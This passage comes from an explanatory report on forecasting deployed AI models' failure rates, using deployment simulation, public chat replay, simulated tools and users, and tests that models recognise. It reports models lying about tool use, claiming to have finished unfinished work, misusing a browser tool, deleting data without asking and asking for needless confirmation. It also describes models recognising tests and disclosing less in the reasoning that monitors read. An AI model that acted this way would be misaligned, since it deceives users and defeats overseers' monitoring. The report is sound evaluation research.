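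A large enough held-out set will usually include a group that the evaluation set missed by chance, which makes the forecast's error visible. But if the source can't produce a group, every held-out set from that source will lack it too, however large. The forecasts could then match the held-out results closely and still be far too low in deployment.

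## Checking forecast failure rates against later deployment

Evaluators who can wait may check a sampler by forecasting a failure rate before release and then measuring the same rate in real use. Held-out queries share any gaps in their source, but the messages users send after release come from the target population itself. The measured rate still has random error because it comes from a sample of traffic. Among 700,000 replies, a failure with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 appears about 70 times, which gives a standard error of 12% of the rate. At 1 per 100,000, it appears about seven times, and the standard error is 38% of the rate.

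Evaluators have to fix the forecast, the definition of each failure, the grader, the dates of measurement and the scoring rule in advance, because each leaves room for favourable choices once the outcome is known. They also need another forecast for comparison. If the previous model had 21 failures per 100,000 and the new one has 22, copying the old rate would have been more accurate than predicting 20, and would have taken no work.

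The forecast for GPT-5.4 is the most thorough public example. In a forum post about it, Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be forecasts that developers score after release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. The candidate model replaces the old model's replies to a uniform sample of recent user messages with its own, and the share of new replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast. Before finalising the grader's instructions, the researchers search these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and add any they find to the list of behaviours to grade. After release, they sample the new model's real conversations and apply the same grader.

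The candidate writes only one reply per conversation, so the method can miss failures that develop as users respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The frame and the later measurements both leave out the traffic listed earlier, such as enterprise accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. A good score therefore shows that a forecast still holds for the same slice of ChatGPT traffic a few months later, but gives no information about other uses, such as companies using the model through the API.

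The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome, while those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

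### Forecasting the direction of change

The easiest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues make it by comparing simulated failure rates for the new and old models, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out. The alternative forecast uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real conversations that the company selected because earlier models had handled them badly. Results on these prompts are available for nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes, which gives 27 cases.

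| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The first row is the study's headline result, 92% for the simulation against 54% for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed any of the hard extremism prompts, so the prediction was no change, which counts as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven. The forum post attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right.

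The table also sorts cases by how much the real rate changed, which nobody knows when making a forecast. An evaluator who sees a large change in a simulation needs to know how often such a forecast comes true. Based on the published rates, the simulation predicted at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of those, which is still a good record. Both misses concerned GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but it rose by about a quarter, and that graphic violence would fall by almost half, but it stayed the same.

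### Forecasting the rate itself

Forecasting the rate is harder, because a bias in the simulation no longer cancels out. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. The next table shows nine of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. Negative numbers in the last column mean the simulation scored better than GPT-5.2's rate did.

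| Behaviour | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | Measured rate | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | −1.9 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 | +3.4 |
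| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |

The worst forecast, for calculator hacking (the misuse of the browser tool first seen in GPT-5.1), was 21 times too low. Chance can't explain the gap, because a simulation of about 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and only about three at the forecast rate. Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety forecast.

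Copying GPT-5.2's rates would have predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as the simulation did. The median error from copying on the 20 behaviours is also about 1.5, and the largest is about 5. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and measured rates over 60 pairs, but the correlation is high mostly because some behaviours are far more common than others under every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying.

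### The scoring rule

The formal comparison uses binomial negative log-likelihood. A forecast p gives every reply the same probability of a flag. If the grader flags K of N replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. A forecast equal to the observed rate, k = K/N, gets the lowest possible score. For rare failures, any other forecast exceeds that minimum by about

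k ln(k/p) − k + p.

A forecast of zero would get an infinitely bad score as soon as one failure occurred. To prevent this, Williams and colleagues turn counts into forecasts with (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is never zero.

The penalty grows with the rate as well as with the relative error. If the real rate is 100 per 100,000, the penalty for a forecast of 50 is 100 × ln 2 − 50 = 19.3, in the units of the table. If the real rate is 10, the penalty for a forecast of 5 is only 1.9. Fabricated facts therefore count for much more than extremism in the table, although the extremism forecast had the larger relative error. The penalty is also larger for overestimates. At a real rate of 100, it is 140 for a forecast ten times too low and 670 for one ten times too high. Most safety evaluators would want the reverse. Williams and colleagues say they care mainly about large multiplicative errors, and chose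 this rule because it matches how the data arise and suits statistical testing.

Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would score better on average than GPT-5.2's rates. To test it, they took the 20 score differences and tried every way of giving each a plus or minus sign, about a million combinations. If neither forecast were better, each sign would be equally likely. In 66% of the combinations, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed average did (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the hypothesis. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. Two common behaviours, fabricated facts and lying about tools, had by far the largest differences, in opposite directions, so the average depends heavily on a few categories.

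Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed. It had a smaller relative error than a forecast of no change on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and on three of the other nine. This pattern is partly automatic, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. The result still shows that the simulation picked up real changes, such as the threefold rise in lying about tools, but nobody can know before release which behaviours will be in the first group.

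The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% figure without mentioning the failed comparison with GPT-5.2's rates. Readers would probably think the forecasts were better than they were.

### Registration and corrections

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and tests, with the first version dated 6 March 2026. They say it preceded GPT-5.4's release, but the measurement window, days 7 to 21 after release, ran from 12 to 26 March, which implies a release on 5 March. The one-day difference hardly matters, because the first measured conversation was still six days away.

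The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 had been in use for six weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the measured rates until the next day. The categories, window, hypotheses and tests stayed the same.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. The first was a bug in the program for the hard-prompt forecasts, which had made that comparison method too weak. The second was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate forecast look much worse than it was.

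| Forecasts | Better than GPT-5.2's rate | p | Better than hard prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The copying error accounts for the whole change in the average score against GPT-5.2's rates. One wrong number among 20 made a slightly worse method look better, another sign of how much this test depends on its most common behaviours.

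After the correction, the p-value for the comparison with hard prompts is still below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the comparison no longer counts as confirmatory. A p-value is valid only if the analysis would have been the same whatever the data showed. Once researchers have seen the results, those results may affect how they look for mistakes and when they stop looking. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is no sign of bias in its favour. But nine categories give only 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them favour the simulation at least as much as the real result does. Two more would have put the p-value above 0.05.

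The hard prompts were also a weak baseline. Williams and colleagues converted prompt failures into a forecast rate by fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales for each category, using only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, for which the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4. Three such errors, on non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism, produced nearly all of the simulation's advantage.

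The forecasts that readers could see at release did worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, lists simulated rates for 11 kinds of disallowed content beside GPT-5.2's rates. The simulated rates were lower for GPT-5.4 in eight of the 11 categories. In the later measurements, the rates rose in eight categories, and the card had predicted the right direction for only four. For hate, the card showed a fall from 27 to 20 per 100,000, while the later study measured a rise from 18 to 39. OpenAI said very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behaviour were unlikely, but the measured rate for extremism rose more than fivefold and the rate for encouragement of emotional reliance rose to about two and a half times its earlier level, both from low rates.

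One probable cause is that the card compared a simulated rate for the new model with what appears to be a real rate for the old one. If the simulation finds too few failures, the new model will look safer than it is. The measurements also changed between the card and the later study, so the study isn't an entirely fair test of the card's forecast. The card puts GPT-5.2's rate of disallowed sexual content at 60 per 100,000, and the later study puts it at 89.

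### Separating replay faults from new requests

A forecast can miss because the replay differs from the real product or because users send different messages to the new model. After release, evaluators can separate these causes by replaying the new model on its own traffic. Let A be the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast. Let B be its simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations, and C the rate measured in real use. Then

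A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

A and B use the same model and replay environment, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. B and C use the same kind of conversations, so apart from random error, they differ because of the replay. If A is 10, B is 15 and C is 30, the new conversations account for a factor of 1.5 and the replay for a factor of 2. The two errors can also cancel: if A is 20, B is 10 and C is 20, the forecast is exactly right even though both parts are off by a factor of 2.

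For GPT-5.4, the replay caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the replay must have contributed a factor of at least 8. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and say they have since fixed it. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search or a file may give a different result when the conversation is replayed.

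This is encouraging, since developers can repair their own software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the conversations in this test changed only moderately. GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 in the same product within a few months, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The A/B factor also combines the effect of new requests with the effect of which model wrote the earlier replies. GPT-5.2 wrote those replies in its own conversations, and a model may behave differently when it continues from another model's text.

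Evaluators can estimate part of the replay fault before release by simulating the current model, whose real rate they can measure. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, compared with a real rate of 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54, much closer to the measured 63.4. Adjusting the forecasts for all nine kinds of content in the hard-prompt comparison this way would have lowered the median error from about 1.5 to 1.25, but would have made the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing worse. This calculation was done in hindsight, and the adjustment can't correct a fault that affects the new model differently from the old one.

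### Rates that change from week to week

A deployment's failure rate can vary from week to week, even under the same model. Williams and colleagues compared this weekly variation with the changes between successive models. For the median behaviour, the variation under one model was larger. The change between models was larger only for the quarter of behaviours that varied most. The comparison excludes GPT-5.4, which had too little data. OpenAI also edited its system prompts during these periods, so some of the variation may come from changes to the product rather than from users.

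A two-week measurement can therefore differ from a forecast partly because of the choice of weeks. Using newer conversations may also help. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, 40 days before the measurement of GPT-5.4 began. Williams and colleagues chose a long period to cover more kinds of use and reduce seasonal effects, but they now think the most recent traffic may have been better.

### Forecasts in later system cards

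OpenAI has continued to publish simulated rates but hasn't always been able to check them. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that about 56 replies per 100,000 would be marked as potential harassment. The card called the method experimental because replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic had shown that some estimates were significantly biased.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that the company couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much for the new measurements to be comparable. The July harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5, yet OpenAI expected about the same amount of disallowed content from both models. Most of the drop must therefore come from a change in what the company measured or how it measured it. To keep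 a forecast checkable, developers have to preserve the old graders and processing and run them on the new model's traffic, even after building something better.

The July card improves on the earlier ones in other ways. It compares simulations with simulations and reports the replay error for GPT-5.5 alongside the new forecasts. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories, where chance could explain them. These results cover only disallowed content, so they don't show whether the repairs would have prevented the miss on calculator hacking. The card reports two statistically significant changes, a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40% in harmful mental-health replies. It uses a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so one of these could easily be a false alarm.

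A second card for the same family, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers updates from August and has no section on deployment simulation, but it does show why real use is worth checking. In conversations with simulated users designed to be difficult, the share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. When OpenAI tried the model on live traffic, it saw no increase in bad replies and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

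OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to the company's own coding work. On 54,218 past tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents these counts mainly as a comparison between the models and as evidence about internal use, since outside customers use the models differently. The comparison could be tested as a forecast if OpenAI measured both models' real rates with the same monitor.

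### One grader, and only released models

The same grader judges replies for both the forecast and the later measurement, so its mistakes can cancel out. If it misses half of all failures, the forecast and the measured rate may both be 10 per 100,000 when the real rate is 20. False alarms can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 30 good replies per 100,000, and the true failure rate is 5 when the simulation implied 1. The forecast is then 31 and the measured rate 35, so a fivefold error looks like a 13% error. To find such mistakes, evaluators would need people, or a different kind of grader, to judge a sample of both flagged and unflagged replies.

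The problem is worse when a grader has to read a model's written reasoning, as it does for several kinds of deception. A model that stopped writing down its intentions would get fewer flags in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast would still look accurate. The monitor in the GPT-6 Astra comparison relied on written reasoning, and according to the same card, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 may therefore reflect Astra disclosing less in its reasoning rather than behaving better. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Astra also behaved better in several tests of its actions.

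Waiting also gives results only for models that a company releases. Suppose two candidates would each fail 10 times per 100,000 in real use, but their forecast rates are 7 and 14. If the developer releases the one with the lower forecast, later traffic will show that 7 was too low, but nobody will learn that 14 was too high. When developers use forecasts to choose between models, the released ones will therefore tend to do somewhat worse than forecast, even if the method is unbiased. Trying each candidate on a small share of live traffic would give results for the rejected ones too, but it would expose some users to a model with a bad forecast.

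## Public and synthetic test cases as substitutes for real use

Deployment simulation requires recent user conversations, which AI companies keep private, so regulators, academics and other outside evaluators must get test cases elsewhere. They can use public chat logs, have a language model write requests, or simulate the users, software tools or traffic that a system will encounter. Each substitute is a different sampling frame with its own error.

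Someone with access to real use can measure how far a substitute's failure rate is from the real one. They run a released model on the substitute and compare its failure rate there with its rate in deployment, using the same grader for both. Repeating this for several models shows whether the error is stable. If the substitute gave about half the real rate every time, outsiders could double its rate for the next model. If it gave a fifth of the real rate for one model and five times the real rate for another, no such correction would work. A company can publish these comparisons without releasing any conversations.

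### Replaying old public conversations

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compares misbehaviour rates on WildChat with rates in deployment. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, by people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. The study used about 100,000 of these conversations, picked at random. Five newer OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each wrote a new final reply to every sampled conversation, and a grader built on GPT-5 checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The deployment rates came from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

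Ninety-five percent of the WildChat rates were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the deployment rates, despite good reasons to expect poor results. The conversations were two to three years old, and people who agree to have their conversations published may avoid sensitive subjects. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

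If replaying WildChat produces a particular failure in 10 of every 100,000 replies, the real rate of that failure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. But the rates of different failures span four orders of magnitude, so WildChat can still show roughly which ones are common and which are rare.

The factor of 11 describes errors near the worst end, whereas Williams and colleagues report averages in the companion paper. Their typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and Sheahan and Carroll added o3 and GPT-5. This difference affects the averages that both reports give for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Both teams also tried hiding the model's written reasoning from the grader, because outsiders usually can't see it.

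| Average WildChat error, misaligned behaviour | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Grader does not see it | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

Sheahan and Carroll say that the added models may change some numbers slightly. But if nothing else changed, a rise from 2.5 to 3.6 means the two added models had an average error above 5. An average over so few models is a weak guide to the next model's error.

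WildChat did much worse on failures involving agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, and found that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. A few very large errors probably account for most of that difference, because the six categories supply 30 of the 95 combinations of model and category, but only about five of the 95 can have been off by more than a factor of 11. The study also took its deployment rates from ChatGPT, where long agent tasks are less common than in a coding tool, so it doesn't establish how badly WildChat would do for a real coding agent.

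Replaying old WildChat conversations reproduced one new failure, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to deployment, even though the models in the original conversations did not show this behavior. Comparisons between models were less reliable. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

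If the developer has published the previous model's measured rates, an outsider may do better by using those as the estimate for the new model. For GPT-5.4, this worked about as well as replaying private conversations. For companies that publish no rates, WildChat may be the best substitute, but nobody has validated it on their models. Williams and colleagues say it may suit OpenAI's models unusually well because its conversations came from ChatGPT users.

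### Test cases written by a language model

Evaluators can also ask a language model to write test cases for dangerous situations that rarely occur in public logs. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates whole conversations designed to draw out deception, attempts to escape oversight and other serious misbehaviour.

Sheahan and Carroll compared Petri's published results with results from WildChat. They had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had Petri scores, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

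Agreement on how models rank gives no information about their failure rates in real use. Suppose three models fail 1, 2 and 4 times per 100,000 real conversations, and 10%, 20% and 40% of the time on written scenarios. The scenarios rank the models correctly but overstate every rate by a factor of 10,000. To get a deployment rate from written cases, evaluators would need to know how often each kind of case occurs in real use.

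The agreement is also hard to interpret as evidence about serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in high-stakes situations. Or common faults such as made-up facts may determine much of the Petri score, in which case both methods mostly measure the same everyday quality. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They had no deployment data for other companies' models, so they couldn't check either ranking against real use.

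### Simulated tools and realism tests

A chat log doesn't contain the files, websites and programs that an agent works with. Even the company that owns the log can't safely replay an agent's session on live systems, because an unreleased model could cause the damage that the test is supposed to forecast. A common solution is to have a second language model simulate each tool's responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and tested how realistic the result was. A judge built on GPT-5.4 read the beginning of a session and two continuations in random order, one real and one with simulated tools, and had to pick the real one. If the judge can't tell them apart, it should pick the simulated continuation half the time.

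At first the judge did so in only 11.6% of comparisons. The researchers then gave the simulator much more to work with:

- the tool responses from the original session, which it could reuse when the new model made the same request;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run many commands for real;
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

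With all four, the figure rose to 49.5%. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. All the models tested in that study were close to chance at telling simulated coding sessions from real ones.

A simulator can pass this test and still give the wrong failure rate. Suppose that in one real session in 1,000, a tool breaks down in an unusual way and the agent responds by deleting files. The agent's real failure rate is then one in 1,000, but if the simulated tools never break down this way, its simulated rate is zero. A judge that recognised every such breakdown would be certain in 0.1% of comparisons and guess in the rest, so it would pick the simulated session as the real one 49.95% of the time. Evaluators would need about four million comparisons to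 distinguish that reliably from 50%. The example is plausible, since Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

The result also depends on the judge, because a figure near 50% may mean either that the sessions are alike or that GPT-5.4 is bad at spotting the differences. The real continuations came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from its successor, GPT-5.5, so the judge missed a change of model as well as a change of tools. Yet the simulation is meant to show whether the new model misbehaves more or less than the old one. A poor result isn't conclusive either, because a judge could recognise simulated tools by an odd date format that has no effect on the agent.

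Comparing failure rates directly is more informative. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently than in real use if it recognises that a test case is artificial. The measured failure rate would then be wrong even if the test cases covered every kind of use in the right proportions.

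To see how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues gave completed conversations with GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also used a monitor to check the original model's reasoning for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading the model.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
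|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real use | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0.8% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.5% | 17% |

The replayed conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones, which is a strong argument for using them. The classifier relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms in real use mainly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

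A model doesn't necessarily behave differently on a test that is easy to recognise. The classifier identified nearly all the mathematics problems as tests, but the model rarely reasoned about grading while solving them, and the right answer is the same whether or not a problem is a test. Tests of honesty or restraint are more vulnerable, because a model could behave well only when the input looks like a test.

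Newer models often suspect they are being tested. AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Evaluators can't rely on models to say so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an earlier AISI result in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

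Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its audits and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of conversations, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. These figures don't show how much this awareness changes a failure rate, or in which direction. Forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

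*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six OpenAI models all heeded warnings they came across during a task less often in a safety test than in similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that models behave better when they recognise a test, so that tests understate failure rates. The models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of the test cases and 5–23% of the real ones.

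Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was testing whether they would respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it was testing whether they would resist malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The two guesses call for opposite responses to the same text, since an agent should obey a genuine warning and ignore an attacker's instruction. The guesses weren't randomly assigned, so a third factor could explain both the guess and the failure, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, while telling it the right purpose substantially raised its success rate and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it.

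Evaluators therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that every test makes a model look too safe. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

A model can still recognize a test that replays real tasks if the tools are simulated. OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that a session is artificial, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may be obviously fake to the next. Realism checks therefore have to be repeated for each new model.

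### Simulated users

Many tests of agents need a user for the agent to talk to, and evaluators usually have a language model play the user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons between simulated and human users were scarce. Two studies from 2026 made such comparisons on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent must change orders or flight bookings. A program decides whether the agent succeeded, mainly by checking the final state of the database.

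Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and ran the same tasks with 31 language models in that role. The agent, always GPT-5.2, failed 36.4% of the time with people and 22.2% of the time with the most favourable simulator. Testing with that simulator alone would therefore have understated the failure rate by about two fifths.

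The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models as customers than with people. These models were more cooperative than people and volunteered more information at the start. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the instructions for the role.

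A simulated user can sound more human without producing a more accurate failure rate. Zhou and colleagues divided the tasks into five levels of difficulty, compared the success rates with simulated and human users at each level, and averaged the gaps. GPT-4o had one of the smallest average gaps, 9.6 percentage points, despite its unusual conversational style. Different groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points on the same measure, so much of GPT-4o's gap may be chance. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told another model to behave more like the people in the study. Some features of its writing became more human, but its average gap grew from 18 to 29 points.

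In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first showed that the agent's success rate depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

They chose the 18 tasks using five simulated runs of each, taking three tasks at every level from no successes to five. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, which looks close, but large errors partly cancelled out:

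| Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Fourth of six levels | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average over all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

Part of the first gap probably comes from how the tasks were chosen. A task with a 30% chance of success fails five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some of the "hardest" tasks may have been easier than they looked. The second gap is harder to explain this way. Rerunning tasks picked for a 60% success rate should, if anything, move the rate up towards the overall average of 68%, but with people it fell to 39%.

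The error also varied by user group. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50% was within one point of the first group's rate but more than ten points too high for the second. An evaluator who validated the simulator only on the first group would have missed the larger error.

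The people in both studies were also playing a part. Paid participants following written instructions may be more patient, or less determined to get a result, than customers who have lost their own money. The automatic check is another weak point, since people in Zhou and colleagues' study considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures.

Neither study provides much evidence about rare failures, since the agents failed in more than a third of the conversations. Measuring a failure rate of one in 1,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate would take about 100,000 conversations with people, about 200 times as many as Zhou and colleagues collected. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and level of difficulty. The smaller set can correct a simulator's estimate of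 common failures, but it will probably not include a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations.

### Simulated traffic

Crash records let researchers check a driving simulator against real failures. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, trained a neural network to imitate drivers at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where they had roadside sensor data, crash videos and police reports. In about 15,000 simulated hours, the traffic produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with a recorded rate of 1.21.

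Yan and colleagues tuned the simulator to produce this match, so it is less impressive than it looks. Because dangerous situations are so rare in the training data, the network alone produced far too many crashes. They added a component that corrects most dangerous movements and lets a few through, and set the share it lets through to fit the recorded crash rate and types of crash. Predicting the crash rate at a different roundabout would have been a real test, but they used their second location, in Germany, only to check normal driving.

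The roundabout was also an unusually easy place to measure a crash rate, because its rate is about 200 times the average for human drivers, which Yan and colleagues put at about one crash per million miles. The figures describe only crashes among human drivers. An automated car's crash rate in the same simulation would depend on how the simulated drivers react to it, and the recorded crashes can't confirm whether those reactions are realistic.

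Some newer work compares simulated and real crashes by type instead of by rate. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), the proportions of 16 crash types in a simulator closely match those in real data. Such a match helps evaluators choose realistic scenarios, but a simulator could match the mix exactly and still produce crashes ten times too often.

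## What cannot be established without the true distribution

Evaluators can measure how far a public or synthetic test set is from real use only if someone can observe real use. Nobody can do so before release, and outsiders often can't afterwards. A better sampler or better analysis of the test results won't make up for this, because two very different target populations can produce exactly the same samples.

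### Two populations that give the same samples

Suppose a system fails on 100 of every million requests in the sampling frame. In real use, 99.9% of requests come from the frame with the same frequencies, and the other 0.1% are of a kind the frame lacks, such as conversations with attached files. In population A, the system handles every request outside the frame correctly, so its overall failure rate is 99.9 per million. In population B, it fails on all of them, so the rate is 1,099.9 per million.

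1. The sampler can draw only from the frame.
2. A and B contain the same requests from the frame, in the same proportions, and the system behaves the same way on them.
3. Every possible sample, including its weights and the grader's verdicts, is therefore equally likely under A and B.
4. Evaluators calculate their estimate from the sample, so every possible estimate is equally likely under A and B too.
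5. The two true rates are 1,000 per million apart, so no estimate can be close to both.

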